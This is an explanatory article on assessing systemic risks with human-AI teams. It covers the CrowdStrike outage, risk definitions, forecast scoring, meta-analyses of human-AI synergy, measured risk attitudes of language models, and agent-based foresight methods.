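# Human-AI Teams in Risk Analysis and When to Trust Them

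## Systemic risks, risk analysis and human-AI teams

A systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through connected systems until a function that society depends on, such as hospital care, payments or the power supply, breaks down. Cyber attacks, climate change and pandemics all carry systemic risks. Analysts in governments, insurance companies and research institutes now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help assess these risks. The software reads reports, ranks warnings, runs simulations and produces forecasts. In a human-AI team, people and an AI system both contribute to the same assessment or decision. It is hard to know how much to trust such a team, mainly because the events that matter most are rare, so there is little evidence to check its answers against.

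### What makes a risk systemic

Much of the early work on systemic risk concerned banks, since one bank's failure can cause others to fail. In 2003 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, applied the idea to threats to infrastructure, health care and telecommunications. *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk* (Liu and Renn, 2025) collects fourteen definitions and cites critics who find the literature imprecise. The definition above follows the part of this literature that treats systemic risk as a threat to a function critical to society.

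By contrast, an insurer assessing car accidents has records of many past crashes, and one driver's crash hardly changes the chance of another's, so last year's crash frequency is a good guide to next year's.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Windows machines that installed the update crashed, and technicians had to repair them one at a time, by hand. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* cites Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million systems were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned hospitals' internet addresses before, during and after the event. They found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for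 which they had data. They judged that 239 of the 1,098 services that stopped responding bore directly on patient care, including fetal monitoring and systems for viewing medical images. Because they measured from outside the hospitals, they could not tell whether staff had found a way around the fault.

The damage extended well beyond hospitals. Fortune's *Cybersecurity firm at heart of massive IT outage* (2024) carried reports that a container port in Gdansk had closed its gates and that customers of at least two large South African banks could not pay by card. Microsoft's cloud service had a separate failure the day before, so the CrowdStrike update may not explain every disruption reported that morning. GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the CrowdStrike crash to human error, and no attack was involved.

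A cascade is a failure in one system that causes failures in others, as when a crashed security program stops a port. Feedback makes cascades worse. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* (Logan, Rachunok and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme event that cuts the power supply. Water treatment, health care, transport and communications then falter, and each disruption worsens the others and delays recovery. For instance, repair crews need working telephones to restore the power that the telephone network runs on. Loops like this make the final loss hard to predict from the size of the first fault.

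Analysts also have few precedents to count. Faulty updates had crashed computers before 2024, but almost never on this scale, and the systems involved had since changed. The relevant knowledge is spread across professions. An engineer who could have spotted the error in the file would not necessarily have known which hospital monitors depended on it, and a nurse on the ward had no reason to have heard of CrowdStrike.

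Conventional risk assessment is poorly suited to systemic risks. As Liu and Renn describe it, analysts identify a hazard, work out who or what is exposed, estimate how much harm a given exposure does, and derive a probability distribution for the damage. They usually assess one hazard at a time, which leaves out interactions between hazards.

### What a risk analysis produces

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They defined risk as the whole set of triplets that answer these questions, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ a measure of the resulting damage.

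With invented numbers, an analysis of a hospital group's records system over the coming year might look like this:

| Longest outage in the year | Probability | Consequence | Probability of this or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour to one day | 0.100 | Canceled appointments | 0.121 |
| One day to one week | 0.020 | Postponed operations | 0.021 |
| More than one week | 0.001 | Closed wards | 0.001 |

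The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of this column against damage a risk curve. They objected to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by consequence to get a single figure. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 billion both come to $1 million, yet a company might absorb the first loss and go bankrupt from the second. For systemic risks, the rare and very large losses are usually the reason for doing the analysis.

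No list of scenarios is complete. Critics of an early nuclear reactor safety study said they worried less about the accidents it listed than about the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism and proposed adding a category called "other," with its own probability. Analysts have at least one piece of evidence for estimating that probability, since nothing in the category has happened yet, but this is weak reassurance when a system is new and changing fast.

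Kaplan and Garrick could assign a probability to a one-time event with no history because they separated frequency, which comes from counting outcomes in repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a degree of belief. Suppose a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A person who is as confident of an event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower gives that event a probability of 0.632.

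Because of this freedom, anyone can produce a probability for anything. One analyst may write "1%" after studying 10,000 comparable cases, and another may write "1%" after a short meeting. A risk description therefore needs a fourth part, the strength of the knowledge behind the answer. *Understanding Risk* (National Academies Press) asks "How certain is this knowledge?" after the other three questions. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) includes a risk description made up of specified consequences, a measure of uncertainty (typically a probability) and the background knowledge that supports both, with a judgment of how strong that knowledge is. *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, by the risk researcher Terje Aven, applies the idea to food safety and calls food safe if the probabilities of harm are small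 enough and the knowledge supporting them is strong enough.

Logan and colleagues argue that the original three questions assume a system with clear borders and traceable consequences. For systemic risks they add four more: over what period, how countermeasures might change the system, what assumptions the model rests on, and for whom the outcome matters. The last question is partly about values, and collecting more data will not settle it.

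### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A probability forecast gives the chance that a stated event will happen by a stated time, such as a 70% chance that a hospital's records system will fail at least once before the end of the year. Forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often that kind of event happens in general. If 5 in 100 similar hospitals had such a failure last year, the base rate is 5%. They then raise or lower that figure to account for how the particular hospital differs from the others.

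Both steps take judgment. "Similar" could mean hospitals of the same size or hospitals with the same software, and each choice gives a different base rate. The standard example of adjustment comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. A professor goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the forecast to nearly zero, while a table of past Fridays will still give 90%.

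Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given 20% happen about 20% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, because someone who gives the base rate every time can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing dangerous years from quiet ones.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

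Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability in forecast i, and oᵢ the outcome. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecaster who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.)

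The score barely penalizes forecasters who dismiss rare events. If a disaster strikes in 2% of years, a forecaster who says 2% every year will average 0.0196 in the long run, while one who says the disaster is impossible will average 0.0200, despite being dangerously wrong. A good average over many ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can judge rare events well.

### What people and machines each bring

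The first well-known attempt to divide work between people and machines came from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, contains eleven statements about what people or machines do better, which became known as the Fitts list. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

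Fitts and his colleagues warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. Computers have long since overtaken people at storing and retrieving information, and they now match or beat them at many kinds of pattern recognition. Critics reviewed in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) raise a deeper objection. They reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths, because handing a task to a machine changes what the remaining people are good and bad at. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough approximation, because people tend to automate the jobs that machines do better.

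Meehl asked whether people really were better at a single item, judgment. His 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' informal forecasts with statistical rules that combined the same information by formula. In one of its examples, a 1920s study of parole in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners on 21 factors, giving one point for each favorable one. Only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. The simple sum did about as well as the better of two prison psychiatrists on each kind of prediction, and it produced a prediction for every prisoner, while the psychiatrists sometimes answered "uncertain."

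Later reviews had similar results. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports one from 2000 that covered 136 comparisons. The formula was clearly more accurate than the experts in 46% of them, about as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in under 6%.

Recht argues that the comparison favors the formula from the start. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 80 of them will stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts success for all 100 will be right 80 times. A psychiatrist who makes exceptions will do better only if more than half of those exceptions are correct, which requires information that is not in the record. So if the future resembles the past and predictions are judged only on average accuracy, the best available strategy is to predict the most common past outcome for people with the same record.

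Meehl's claim covered only questions with a short list of possible answers and a fixed set of data that a machine could use. He thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Sorting many similar security alerts comes close to meeting these conditions, but working out how a new virus might disrupt food supplies does not, because there are few past cases to count and nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance.

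Machines have since moved into that second area too. For decades the tools were statistical models, which people fitted to tables of past cases to predict one defined outcome. Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and as a result they can summarize a report, propose scenarios or give a probability on almost any question. An agent is a language model with access to tools such as web search, databases and program code, which it uses over many steps with little supervision. Machines can now analyze material that once needed a human reader, such as a doctor's notes. Anyone could check Burgess's sum by hand and see the cases behind it. But when a language model puts the chance of a port closure at 3%, there may be no table of past closures behind the number, and the model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at that number.

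In a risk analysis, machines contribute volume, speed, consistency and, increasingly, ideas. People add facts missing from the data, like the broken leg, and have contacts who can confirm or correct those facts. They also decide which losses count and are accountable for the result.

A human-AI team achieves augmentation if it does better than the people would alone, and synergy if it does better than both the people alone and the AI alone. If analysts score 0.20 on a set of forecasts, the AI 0.15 and the team 0.17, where lower is better, the team has achieved augmentation without synergy. On accuracy alone, using the AI's forecasts unchanged would have been better.

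Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do its task well. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whether or not one trusts it. An analyst with an hour to clear 500 alerts may follow a ranking that he or she does not trust, and another analyst may trust the same system but ignore its output. Trust is warranted only if it comes from the system's actual ability to do the task, but a fluent answer or a good record on an easier task can also produce trust.

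## Dividing the work between people and machines

Suppose a health ministry has a unit that assesses the risk of computer failures in 400 hospitals. The unit receives thousands of incident reports a week and can inspect ten hospitals a month. It could use an AI system in four main ways. The system can recommend hospitals and leave the choice to an official. It can discard the reports that look harmless, so that analysts read only the rest. It can do some steps of the analysis while people do others. Or it can send out the inspectors itself, with people checking a sample of its choices later.

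### Four arrangements and how they fail

Researchers have mostly studied AI as an adviser. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, and in more than 95% of the human-AI systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This arrangement lets an official add facts that the system lacks, such as that a hospital replaced its servers last week, and makes it clear who is accountable for the choice. But officials have to tell good advice from bad. Those who know less than the system will often overrule it when it is right, and those in a hurry will approve whatever it recommends.

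Filtering makes sense when there is too much for people to read, but nobody sees what the filter discards. Suppose that ten of 10,000 reports point to a serious fault, and that the filter passes 200 reports, including nine of the ten. The analysts will probably be impressed, since nearly one in twenty of the reports they read now matters, compared with one in a thousand before. The tenth report is among the 9,800 discards, and analysts who read 500 of those at random have about a 5% chance of finding it. It may also be the most important of the ten, because a filter that learned from past faults is most likely to miss a new kind.

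In a milder version, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the doubtful ones to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments on how to help people with these doubtful cases, on which they were more accurate than the AI assistant. The help that worked best across all cases did not work best on the doubtful ones. Showing people only the evidence avoided over-reliance, but as they improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping and leading forms of AI assistance made their work worse.

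Splitting the analysis into sub-tasks lets each side do what it does better. In the ministry, the AI could work out from the reports which software each hospital runs and list ways a failure might spread, while analysts phone the hospitals and judge how bad each failure would be. *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, by Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, summarizes a test of such a split, in which Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT and other language models to list the ways a product could fail and suggest remedies. Safety experts found the answers inconsistent, generic and sometimes unrealistic, but the researchers still thought the models could supply first ideas for experts to criticize and refine. The test was published in 2025, so today's models would probably do better. The weak point of the arrangement is the handover, because if the AI's list leaves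 out a scenario, the analysts may carefully estimate every scenario they are given and still miss the failure that happens.

The argument for letting the AI decide is speed, since waiting for a person sometimes does more harm than an occasional mistake. *TransmiRisk-AI* (2026) proposes such a system for diseases that pass from animals to people. One agent computes risk scores, another can start an intervention, and a third logs every decision so that people can audit them. The audit comes after the action, which is too late if the action was harmful and irreversible. Auditors who check only a small sample of decisions will also probably miss rare errors.

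### Can risk analysis be fully automated?

*Artificial intelligence for risk analysis* (Stødle, Flage and colleagues, 2025) treats any use of AI in the field as a process with an input, an algorithm and an output, and connects that process to three tasks in describing a risk. Consequence characterization covers what could happen and how bad it would be. Uncertainty characterization covers how likely it is and how sure anyone can be of that. Knowledge management covers gathering and organizing the information behind both. In the ministry, the same incident reports could go into an algorithm that lists the hospital services an outage would stop, one that estimates the chance of an outage, or one that flags hospitals that have reported nothing for a year.

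AI has not helped equally with all three. Thekdi, Tatar and colleagues surveyed the literature in 2022 for *Disaster risk and artificial intelligence* and found that AI helped mainly in assessing consequences. They also noted difficulties with validation, the analysis of uncertainty and the large amounts of training data required.

Stødle and colleagues conclude that risk analysts could use AI more than they do, but that nobody can fully automate the analysis or the decisions that follow from it. One of their two reasons is that uncertainty is hard to represent properly, because a probability has to come with a judgment of how strong the knowledge behind it is. *Out of sight but still in mind* argues that an analyst making that judgment also has to consider what is missing from the data, which an algorithm that works only from its input has no obvious way to do.

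This reason is weaker for language models than for older statistical models. A language model can list the information it would need and describe its evidence as thin. Analysts can test whether those descriptions are accurate, for example by checking whether the model's estimates are worse when it describes the evidence as thin. People are not especially good at noticing missing knowledge either.

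The other reason is that decisions should be risk-informed rather than risk-based. A risk-based decision depends only on the estimated risks, so the ministry would inspect the ten hospitals with the largest expected losses. A risk-informed decision also takes other considerations into account. The ministry might inspect a small island hospital that ranks fortieth because the islanders have no other. Better predictions would not remove the need for this judgment. Programmers could add a rule favoring islands, but somebody would still have to choose the rule and take responsibility for it. This is a reason to keep people in charge of value judgments, but an AI could still do nearly all of the estimation.

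### Every recommendation carries an attitude to risk

In *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, Paté-Cornell (2025) distinguishes information from decisions. Information should be neutral, and people can usually check it. A recommendation also depends on how much risk someone is willing to accept, which has no correct answer.

For example, suppose an earthquake has trapped people at two sites, and a commander can send rescuers to only one. The rescuers have a 60% chance of saving 40 people at site A and a 40% chance of saving 70 at site B. If they fail, they save nobody. Two commanders agree on these numbers.

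- One counts every life equally and compares the expected numbers saved. Site A gives 0.6 × 40 = 24 and site B gives 0.4 × 70 = 28, so this commander chooses B.
- The other especially wants to avoid saving nobody, and values saving x people at √x. Site A gives 0.6 × √40 ≈ 3.8 and site B gives 0.4 × √70 ≈ 3.3, so this commander chooses A, and would switch only if site B held more than 90 people.

Neither commander has made a factual or arithmetical mistake. Economists use a utility function, U(x), to turn outcomes into values. Paté-Cornell measures the attitude to risk as −U″(x)/U′(x), which describes how quickly the value of an additional unit falls. This measure is zero for the first commander and 1/(2x) for the second. An AI that recommends a site has to apply some attitude to risk, whether or not anyone chose it.

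In Paté-Cornell's framework, analysts write the utility function into the system, so they can inspect and change it. Nobody writes one into a language model, so users have to infer its attitude to risk from its choices. Cohen, Littor and colleagues did this for eight models in *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* (2026), using a choice much like the commander's. They kept the 60% chance of saving 40 people fixed and varied the number of people at the riskier site until the model's preference switched. A model that maximized the expected number saved would switch at 60. Six of the models switched between 58 and 62. The other two, both from Anthropic, were more cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched at 74 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 80. When the researchers added the expected number of lives saved to the question, which gave the models no new facts, those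 figures fell to 66 and 62, though the drop for Haiku could have been due to chance. Newer models have since replaced these, but an agency can easily repeat the test on any model it plans to use.

In one of Paté-Cornell's cases, a woman's breast scan and needle biopsy found no cancer but left some blurriness in the image. An AI system recommended a surgical test. She declined it and was still free of cancer 25 years later, though a single good outcome is little evidence that she chose well. The disagreement was partly about facts, because she had more information about her own health than the system did. But to judge the recommendation properly, she also needed to know how cautious the system was.

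Matching the system to a single user is feasible. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* describes collecting a person's choices or judgments about uncertain options, fitting a model of the risk attitude behind them, and using that model to select actions. A public agency acts for many people who disagree, so it has to choose a risk attitude and defend it. This applies even if the AI only filters reports, because setting the filter to discard those with less than a 1% chance of a serious fault means deciding how many missed faults to accept for each hour of reading saved.

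### People as handlers

People find it hard to supervise a system when they cannot see how it reaches its answers. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (July 2026), Wood suggests that they should act less like users of a tool and more like handlers of a working dog. A dog handler doesn't know what goes on in the animal's brain but has spent enough time with it to sense when it is likely to misbehave. According to Wood, this kind of trust comes from familiarity rather than transparency. Handlers should therefore be present while developers train the system, and should see its mistakes and try to trick it. In the field they decide when to use it, can refuse to use it, and bear responsibility for what it does. Afterward they help find out what went wrong.

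Wood writes mainly about weapons and offers the idea as a sketch that still needs testing. Wood also notes that dogs and software differ: a frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, while a fault in a networked AI can appear everywhere at once. People may also grow too attached to machines, like the soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

Most risk analysts rent a model that a company trained elsewhere and may replace within months, so any feel they developed for the old one may no longer apply. A dog handler also finds out within seconds whether a command worked, while an analyst who estimates the chance of a nationwide hospital outage may wait decades for feedback. Analysts can become familiar with a system on tasks with frequent feedback, such as sorting incident reports, but on rare events familiarity may only make them more confident. An agency could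 also unfairly name someone as the responsible handler without giving that person the time or authority to stop the system. Some of Wood's suggestions are still easy to adopt. The ministry could have its analysts try to break the system before they rely on it, and give them the power to switch it off.

### The case for leaving people out

All of these proposals assume that people add something. *In Praise of Computation* argues for using algorithms in risk assessment, saying they are free of inconsistency, or "noise," and often of cognitive biases too. A person given the same file on two different days may reach different conclusions. The point about noise is strongest for fixed formulas, since a language model can also give different answers to the same question, which is why Cohen and colleagues asked each question 50 times. But an agency can average 50 answers from a model in minutes,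 while few agencies can ask 50 analysts.

A person can also make a good AI's answer worse. One way is correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same information. Suppose the base rate of a serious fault is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and an engineer's report multiplies the odds by four. An AI that has read the report correctly estimates odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%. If an analyst who has read the same report counts the AI's answer as separate confirmation, they multiply the odds by four again and get 16 to 9, or 64%.

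*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out the consequences mathematically. If people make this mistake, there is a level of AI ability above which the AI alone beats both the unassisted person and the person with AI help. The more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the lower that level is. With severe overlap, using the AI alone is best as soon as it is more capable than the person. With moderate overlap, the AI has to be better by some margin, because the person still contributes something new. If people combined the information perfectly, using the AI alone would never be best, because they would take its answer and add only the information it lacked.

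These results follow from the model's assumptions, and real analysts also make other mistakes. The practical lesson is to ask what the person knows that the AI doesn't. An analyst who reads the same reports as the AI has little to add to its probability estimate, but may have a lot to add after phoning the hospital.

Vaccaro and colleagues note in their 2024 review that people may be worth including even when the AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but very serious errors. An agency would need evidence that its people do prevent such errors.

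### What the experiments found

To combine results from experiments that measure different things, researchers convert each one to a common scale. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores:

g = J × (average of the team − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

J is slightly less than 1 and corrects for small samples. If analysts working alone average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, and analysts with AI help average 65.3, then g is about 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted analyst would do better than about 70% of unassisted ones. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

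The 2024 review covered experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review in October 2026 for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. AI agents did nearly all the work for the new review, which is set to update itself as new studies appear. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

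| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | g = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Number of effects | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with the better of people or AI | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Number of effects | 370 | 171 |

The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals. On average, both analyses found augmentation but not synergy. People did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

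The second finding of the update rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, while 451 compared teams with people. Those 54 may be unusual, since researchers can test the AI alone only on tasks it can do by itself. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed outliers, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams because it uses whichever of the person or the AI scored higher in that experiment, and in a small experiment the higher score is partly luck.

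Results also varied widely between experiments. More than 90% of this variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, so a particular team may do far better or worse than average. The reviewers looked for characteristics, known as moderators, that could explain these differences.

Team performance depended most on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In the 2024 review, teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the team 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to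 trust the AI. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, though, because when the AI is far ahead, a team has plenty of room to improve on people but little room to improve on the AI.

Division of labor looks promising, but only four effects in the 2024 review came from experiments that assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, and their average (g = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference in the 2024 review but were associated with more augmentation in the update. This might be because language models write more useful explanations, or because the newer experiments differ in other ways.

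The type of task may also matter to risk analysts. In a 2024 meta-analysis, on tasks that involved choosing between options or giving a number, human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero. Estimating a probability is the first type of task, and writing scenarios is the second.

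These results do not show that an agency would do better by changing how it divides the work. Researchers did not randomly assign the 420 papers to divide labor or not. Those who divided it may have chosen tasks that split easily, such as writing, and AI may help with those tasks whether or not labor is divided. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed each study characteristic separately, so they cannot distinguish the effect of dividing labor from the effect of the task. They also did not correct for the number of characteristics they tested. Testing 20 irrelevant characteristics at the usual 5% level should produce about one false positive on average.

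In the update itself, AI made the decisions and people audited them. OpenAI models screened 15,495 records, passed 2,403 to the next stage, selected 420 papers and extracted the numbers from them. The human researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as only a sanity check. They also had an Anthropic model recheck 30 papers per stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But even if one paper in ten contained such an error, a perfect auditor checking 30 papers would have about a 4% chance of finding none. Models from different companies may also misread the same table in the same way. When the screening agent wrongly rejects a paper, that paper's results are missing from every later stage.

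The main reason to believe the update is that it agrees with the 2024 review, which people compiled by hand from different studies. Both analyses include only published experiments, many of which tested AI systems weaker than those now available. As AI improves, it will more often outperform people when each works alone, and people will find it harder to improve its answers.

### A trial an agency could run

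Since the averages are a poor guide to how any particular team will perform, an agency should test its own. It needs to record the assessments made by people alone, the AI alone and the team on the same cases, and compare all three with what happened. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) describes how to tell from these assessments and outcomes whether AI help improves people's work, impairs it or leaves them with nothing to add.

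The ministry could ask whether the records system at each of its 400 hospitals will be down for more than four hours at some point in the next 30 days. Each of 20 analysts would forecast 20 hospitals alone and 20 others with the AI's help, so that every hospital gets one forecast of each kind. The ministry would assign the hospitals at random, and half of the analysts would start with the AI and half without it. The AI would also forecast all 400 by itself, with its version and instructions fixed in advance. Because the outcomes are still in the future, they cannot be in the model's training data.

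A trial can be small if each analyst works both ways. If the ministry instead split its analysts into two groups, it would need about 57 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.53, and about 130 in each for an effect of 0.35.

After 30 days the ministry calculates a Brier score for each arm. If 10% of the hospitals have an outage, someone who says 10% every time will score 0.090, and a useful forecaster has to score lower. With invented scores, the results might lead to these decisions:

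| People alone | AI alone | Team | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.072 | Keep the team |
| 0.085 | 0.070 | 0.078 | Use the AI's forecasts and give the analysts other sub-tasks |
| 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.080 | Leave the forecasts to people |
| 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.086 | Drop this arrangement and try another |

Small gaps like these could be luck, so the ministry should calculate the uncertainty around each difference and decide beforehand how large a difference would change its practice. It should use the first month to find out whether people or the AI do better alone, then run a second round that compares the team with that winner on new outcomes, to avoid rewarding a lucky score. It should also record the hours each arm took and the outages each missed, because a team with a slightly worse score may be the better choice if it catches the outages that close emergency rooms.

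A trial of this size would include about 40 ordinary outages and perhaps one that lasted a week, so it could not show who is better at predicting long ones. The ministry should repeat the trial whenever the supplier changes the model. It should also do so as the analysts gain experience, because the raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* eventually did worse with help that had once been useful.

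## Finding risks and tracing how they spread

A ministry can run a forecasting trial on hospital computer failures only because someone has already identified them as a risk. Before estimating any probabilities, a team has to answer Kaplan and Garrick's first question: what can go wrong? For a systemic risk, this means listing the events that could trigger it and mapping the chains that lead from each event to serious harm.

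### How people map risks

In participatory systems mapping, people from different fields draw a shared diagram of causes and effects. Each box is a factor, such as poor soil, and each arrow means that one factor affects another. Oliver, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Appraising cascading systemic risks, ‘watchpoints’, and interventions*, describe a UK pilot that applied the method to air quality, biosecurity (here mainly diseases that pass from animals to people) and food security. They recruited 12 experts for each topic, choosing them to cover politics, economics, society, technology, law and the environment. With the 14 members of the project team, 50 people took part. They worked in four steps:

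1. Before the first workshop, each expert described three chains of events that could end in harm to people's health in the UK. The project team merged related chains into maps and called each chain a risk cascade.
2. In the first round of workshops, the experts corrected the boxes and arrows. They also added interventions, which are actions that could reduce the risk, and watchpoints, which are data sources that would show a cascade becoming more likely.
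3. The experts scored every cascade for likelihood and impact. A second round of workshops examined four high-scoring cascades per topic and asked whether the proposed interventions would be enough.
4. A final workshop looked for interventions that would reduce risks in more than one topic, or reduce one risk while increasing another.

An agency choosing a watchpoint for crop pollination could measure how much pollen reaches the crops. Oliver and colleagues suggest that the variety of pollinating species would give an earlier warning, because pollination can hold steady as species disappear, until it suddenly falls.

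The seven workshops produced 39 risk cascades and 681 watchpoints and interventions. Working on three topics at once was useful, since the experts judged that 34 of the 49 biosecurity interventions would also make food supplies safer.

The project took 12 months, but Oliver and colleagues wished they had had more time, including for a separate workshop on watchpoints. The experts liked to discuss current problems, such as labor shortages and protests over home insulation, and they neglected cyber risks in all three topics. The air quality group was strong on the environment and politics but weaker on technology, economics and law. Some important watchpoints may be known only inside government. The method also largely left out compounding risks, in which slow changes make a system more fragile. Most of the cascades were roughly straight lines, so they probably understate feedback loops. The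 maps record the beliefs of a few dozen people, and nobody has yet compared those beliefs with what happened.

### The Futures Wheel with AI agents

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do similar work. The study used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method from the 1970s. Participants write a trend or event in the middle of a page and ask what happens next. They write the answers in a ring around it, then repeat the question for each answer, usually until they have three rings.

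The researchers replaced the participants with six agents, which were simpler than most because they had no tools and no memory beyond the text the researchers gave them. Each was a copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the consequences in the outer ring were negative.

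The agents worked separately and never saw one another's answers. One of the test cases was a "griefbot," a program that imitates a dead relative. The analysis went as follows:

1. **First-order consequences.** Each agent listed immediate effects, such as families chatting with the avatar every day.
2. **Second-order consequences.** For each of these effects, the agent listed what would follow, such as lawsuits between relatives over misuse of the avatar.
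3. **Systemic consequences.** The agent then extended each chain to an effect on society as a whole, such as overloaded courts. The instructions defined a systemic consequence as one with a significant effect on international markets or on public health, safety, rights or society, which could spread at scale.
4. **Filtering.** Each agent labeled its own systemic consequences as risks, benefits or unclear. When three of the researchers labeled 75 consequences themselves, the agents had caught all 25 that the researchers considered risks.
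5. **Removing duplicates.** Another model compared the six lists and removed items with the same meaning.

An average run on the griefbot produced 110 systemic consequences, of which 58 were risks and 47 remained after duplicates were removed. A run took about two minutes and cost less than ten cents. New risks kept appearing for about 20 runs, then became rare, probably because the model had reached the limit of what it could generate rather than because the list was complete.

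The other three cases were a chatbot companion, a toy that answers children's science questions, and a hypothetical app that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople each made a Futures Wheel alone, though some could ask an AI for suggestions. A panel of 170 professionals then rated 103 risks the agents had identified, and a different panel of 120 rated 89 that people had identified. Neither panel knew where the risks had come from.

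| | Agents | People alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks per case | 21–31 | Experts 7–17, laypeople 14–20 | Experts 23–32, laypeople 13–23 |
| Share that raters judged systemic | 93% overall | 12–43% in most groups | 43–63% |

Among people working alone, the exception was the experts on the assisted-dying app, whose risks were all judged systemic. Raters considered the risks people listed less original than the agents', but more likely and more severe. This makes sense if people mostly list dangers they have seen or can easily imagine.

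The 93% figure probably overstates the agents' performance. The agents' instructions defined "systemic," and the raters saw a definition of it on every card. Many of the agents' risks also contain words such as "globally" and "widespread," which make almost any problem sound systemic. Seven senior specialists, who examined the risks more closely, judged about 75% of them systemic. They rejected some as true of any AI product, such as data breaches, and others as too vague, such as "changes in family values." In other cases they could not see how the technology would cause the harm; one specialist, for example, doubted that griefbots could make social cohesion collapse.

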